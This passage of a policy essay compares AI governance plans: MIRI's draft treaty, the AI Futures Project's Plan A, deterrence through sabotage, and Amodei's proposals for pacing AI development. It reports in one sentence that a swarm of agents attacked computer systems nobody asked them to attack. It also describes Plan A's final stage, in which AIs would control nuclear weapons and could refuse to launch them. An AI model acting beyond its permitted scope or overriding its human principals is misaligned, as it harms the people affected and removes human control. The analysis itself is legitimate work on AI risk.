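These powers follow from premise 2, which Scher and colleagues accept. They compare their draft with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Four failures in half a century would be a good record for most treaties, but it would be too many here if one superintelligence is enough to kill everyone.

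The right to strike creates its own danger, because a member with credible evidence may act alone and the two leading powers review the attack only afterwards. This recreates the unilateralist's curse. If five states could strike a suspected project, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging that it must, there would be a 23 per cent chance that at least one attacked a harmless data centre.

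Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this, and they suggest introducing it in stages. They argue that smaller measures would not last. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between only the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years.

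### Slow progress under joint control

The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, published a different plan, called Plan A, in July 2026. Scott Alexander uses the same name for the global pause he prefers, but for most of its duration this plan slows AI down instead of stopping it. Thomas Larsen of the project told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" rather than one.

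Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the heavy electricity use of data centres, then move them to sites that both countries could inspect. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

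Companies would continue to train and sell models, but only up to a capability ceiling that both countries raised together. Development would stop in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human minds. People would then keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to solve alignment. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* notes that the plan would also let many companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so no small group would have a temporary monopoly on superintelligence.

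The project aims to finish within a decade or two, partly because agreements break down. Alexander cites New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until it expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which he says barely lasted two years. A treaty with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year has a 60 per cent chance of surviving for ten years but only an 8 per cent chance of surviving for fifty. This is a problem for MIRI's draft, which may have to last for decades. Another reason for haste is that a cheating government could use the missing 1.5 per cent of chips to develop a dangerous AI in secret, though by the project's estimate this would take more than ten years.

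Alexander calls the deal "trustless" because it is supposed to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that each side would still have to trust the original declarations of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. By the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist yet. Even if inspectors can tell whether a country is complying, they cannot give it a reason to keep complying when its leaders or relative power change.

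The plan does give each side a reason to comply, which is the threat that the other could destroy its AI data centres. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for not explaining how the two countries would settle a disagreement before it came to that, and asks whether they are to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". MIRI's draft handles disputes better. A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, and the council could then demand more monitoring or call for sanctions. But the United States and China would run the council by consensus, so the procedure would be weakest in a dispute between those two.

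### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that threats might restrain states even without a signed agreement. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with hacking and ending with attacks on data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try.

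Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff could be fairly stable because large AI projects are easy to sabotage. They propose that rivals make it more stable by agreeing in advance how a conflict should escalate and by letting each other see more of what happens inside data centres. They also propose keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

Deterrence's main advantage is that it requires little trust and no new institution. It fits Buterin's pluralism in that nobody rules anybody else, but its reliance on the threat of attack does not fit.

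Deterrence is also aimed at a slightly different danger, which is dominance by a rival state rather than takeover by an AI. A state has a clear reason to sabotage a rival that is pulling ahead. But if two states advance at the same speed, neither is making a bid for dominance, and both could end up with a misaligned superintelligence. Deterrence prevents this only if governments fear the AI itself as well as the country that owns it. They would also have to detect dangerous progress in time. A data centre the size of a town is hard to hide, but a discovery that lets an existing data centre train a much more powerful system may not show up in satellite images.

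### Whether one country can slow down alone

Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives more weight to what companies and democratic governments can do by themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he became convinced of the need to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order. AI companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

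Anthropic cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for the pause mechanism it had called for, but gave few details, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) outlined American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks and accept outside tests and embedded evaluators, and the government could block dangerous models. He also proposed a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

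The AI Futures Project replied the next day with *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, in which Lifland (2026) supports most of these measures but thinks they would gain far too little time. The project's model predicts that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if it kept this up throughout the takeoff. Anthropic also decided to postpone one large training run by six weeks, but this would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days because its other research continued.

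Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or MIRI's treaty. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

The dispute is about how long alignment will take. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, whereas Lifland thinks many years are necessary. Even if Amodei is right, a purely domestic slowdown looks too short. Epoch AI puts the American lead at seven months on average, so a year's delay would use it all up unless China slowed down too. China might slow down somewhat, since its companies learn from American models and would have less to copy. The project's forecasts are also very uncertain, and Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the waiting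 period. But an agency worried about losing to China would find it hard to lengthen it by much, so Amodei's third step matters more than its place in the list suggests.

### Is such a regime a singleton?

A singleton can stop every challenger and control matters such as taxes and territory. The designs differ in how close they come to these two powers.

| | Buterin's signatures | MIRI's draft treaty | AI Futures' Plan A | Deterrence |
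|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a veto? | Any of three international bodies can stop all locked hardware | The United States and China | The United States and China | Any state that can sabotage the others |
| Who can leave? | Any country that can make chips without the lock | Any member, after 12 months' notice and the surrender of its large chip clusters | Either power, at the risk of losing its data centres | Nobody has joined anything |
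| What do the rules cover? | Industrial AI hardware | Large training runs, AI chips and some research | AI chips, AI capability and, later, very fast economic growth | Bids for dominance through AI |
| How does it end? | The pause lasts one or two years | Leaders decide that superintelligence is safe to develop | Aligned AIs take control of the most dangerous weapons, perhaps around 2040 | No planned end |
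| Could it stop every challenger? | No, only those with locked hardware | Only if the United States and China agree, and hardly either of them | The same at first, but probably yes after the handover | No |
| Would it control taxes and territory? | No | No | No | No |

None of them begins as a singleton. MIRI's draft even forbids members to use enforcement as a pretext for annexing land or changing a regime. But the authority in Bostrom's vulnerable world did not need control over taxes and territory either, so the power to stop challengers is the more important test of a singleton.

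How well MIRI's treaty does on that test depends on the country. Brazil could not outvote the two leading powers. If it left, it would have to give up its large chip clusters, and other countries could still attack it if it began to build a superintelligence. For Brazil, the treaty is close to a singleton whose authority covers only AI. But China could veto any decision of the council, and nobody could safely bomb its data centres. The result is joint rule over AI by two powers, which stays limited to AI as long as they distrust each other too much to use their inspectors and their right to strike for anything else.

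Kokotajlo made a similar point when he discussed Buterin's essay on *AI 2027* in 2025. He wanted governments to regulate AGI together. He granted that this would be "one hegemon" in some sense, but only in the way that the UN Security Council is one, "not in the really dangerous sense". Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that the comparison showed why joint regulation would fail. The Council's permanent members regularly use their vetoes to protect themselves and their allies. He thought a binding AGI treaty was far off unless the Council changed drastically, although the United States and China could in theory make one between themselves.

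Both of them are right about the veto, which keeps the Council from becoming a world government but also keeps it from acting. How much a veto would harm a treaty on AI depends on what happens when the members cannot agree. A deadlock in the Security Council usually leaves an aggressor free to continue. Under MIRI's draft, the existing limits stay in force until both the United States and China agree to relax them, and under Plan A the ceiling does not rise. In Buterin's scheme, a deadlock switches the hardware off. A veto is therefore much less harmful to a standing ban than to a body that has to approve each new action. Its main drawback in MIRI's draft is that surprise inspections need consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites and leave the other to rely on its spies.

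In the last stage of Plan A, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, the AIs would take over what *Introducing Plan A* calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, while people kept the "policy layer". A president would still make everyday decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them. If the AIs of different countries settled their conflicts by bargaining, as Alexander expects, they could together prevent anyone from challenging the arrangement. This would be very nearly the unobtrusive machine singleton that Bostrom described in 2005. Plan A would therefore delay a singleton by a decade or more, in the hope of getting a better one.

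### When training becomes cheap

All these designs except liability depend on dangerous AI needing a lot of hardware, and the amount it needs is falling. Buterin expects a laptop to be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today, so he calls both liability and the pause button stopgaps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year.

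The lower limit in MIRI's draft is a hundredth of the upper one. If the computing needed to train a given system falls by a factor of *k* each year, a system that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP will take only 10<sup>22</sup> after ln 100 / ln *k* years. From then on, a developer could train it without approval in a week on 16 H100s.

| Annual fall in the computing needed | Years until training drops below the lower limit |
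|---|---|
| Factor of 3 (the recent trend) | 4.2 |
| Factor of 2 | 6.6 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 11.4 |
| Factor of 1.1 | 48 |

Buterin's pause of one or two years could work even if the trend continued. A ten-year plan would need research to slow to about half its usual rate or less, measured by how fast the logarithm of the computing required falls. A halt of several decades would need research to stop almost completely. The table may be too pessimistic, because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system needs, and MIRI's team set the limits low to be safe. If such a system needed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today, the recent trend would take ten and a half years to bring that down to 10<sup>22</sup>.

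The table could also be too optimistic. Progress sometimes comes in jumps. The invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have saved about two years' worth of computing at once. A completely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips from the start.

For these reasons MIRI's draft has to ban research, although its drafters say they dislike doing so. Inspectors would also find this ban the hardest part to verify. Spies would probably notice a project with thousands of chips, but a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers could escape attention. The draft would let the coalition lower its limits as training became cheaper, but each reduction would bring more computers under inspection, eventually including home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. Alexander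 likewise says that stopping such progress completely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions".

Premise 4 is most convincing at that point. Rival states can monitor data centres together because the centres are few and easy to find. To monitor every laptop, they would need something like Bostrom's Panopticon, whether one government ran it or two hundred did. An agreement can therefore show that premise 4 is false for some years, perhaps many, but not indefinitely. The agreement's value depends on what people do in the meantime. Buterin would use the time to build defences, while MIRI and the AI Futures Project would use it mainly to solve alignment.

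### What restraint costs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "capability restraint" for a society's ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. He treats it as one of the main protections against dangerous AI, but it has serious drawbacks. MIRI acknowledges that its treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, expose secrets to foreign inspectors and hurt industry and financial markets. Alexander, who supports Plan A, worries that preventing technological progress has usually led to avoidable poverty and death. He adds that waiting for safe AI leaves people exposed for longer to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which it might have helped to prevent.

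Pluralists will be more concerned about power. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse their ability to track chips and researchers, but answer that the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. This is a good reply if superintelligence is close. If it is several decades away, the treaty would create new surveillance powers long before there was such a monopoly to prevent.

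The treaty would also interfere with part of Buterin's programme, the personal AI meant to protect people from manipulation. The draft restricts research into better AI and could restrict research into consumer hardware that trains it efficiently. People could keep the assistants they already had, but if someone outside the treaty secretly built a more persuasive AI, those assistants would be out of date and the law would forbid most of the research needed to improve them.
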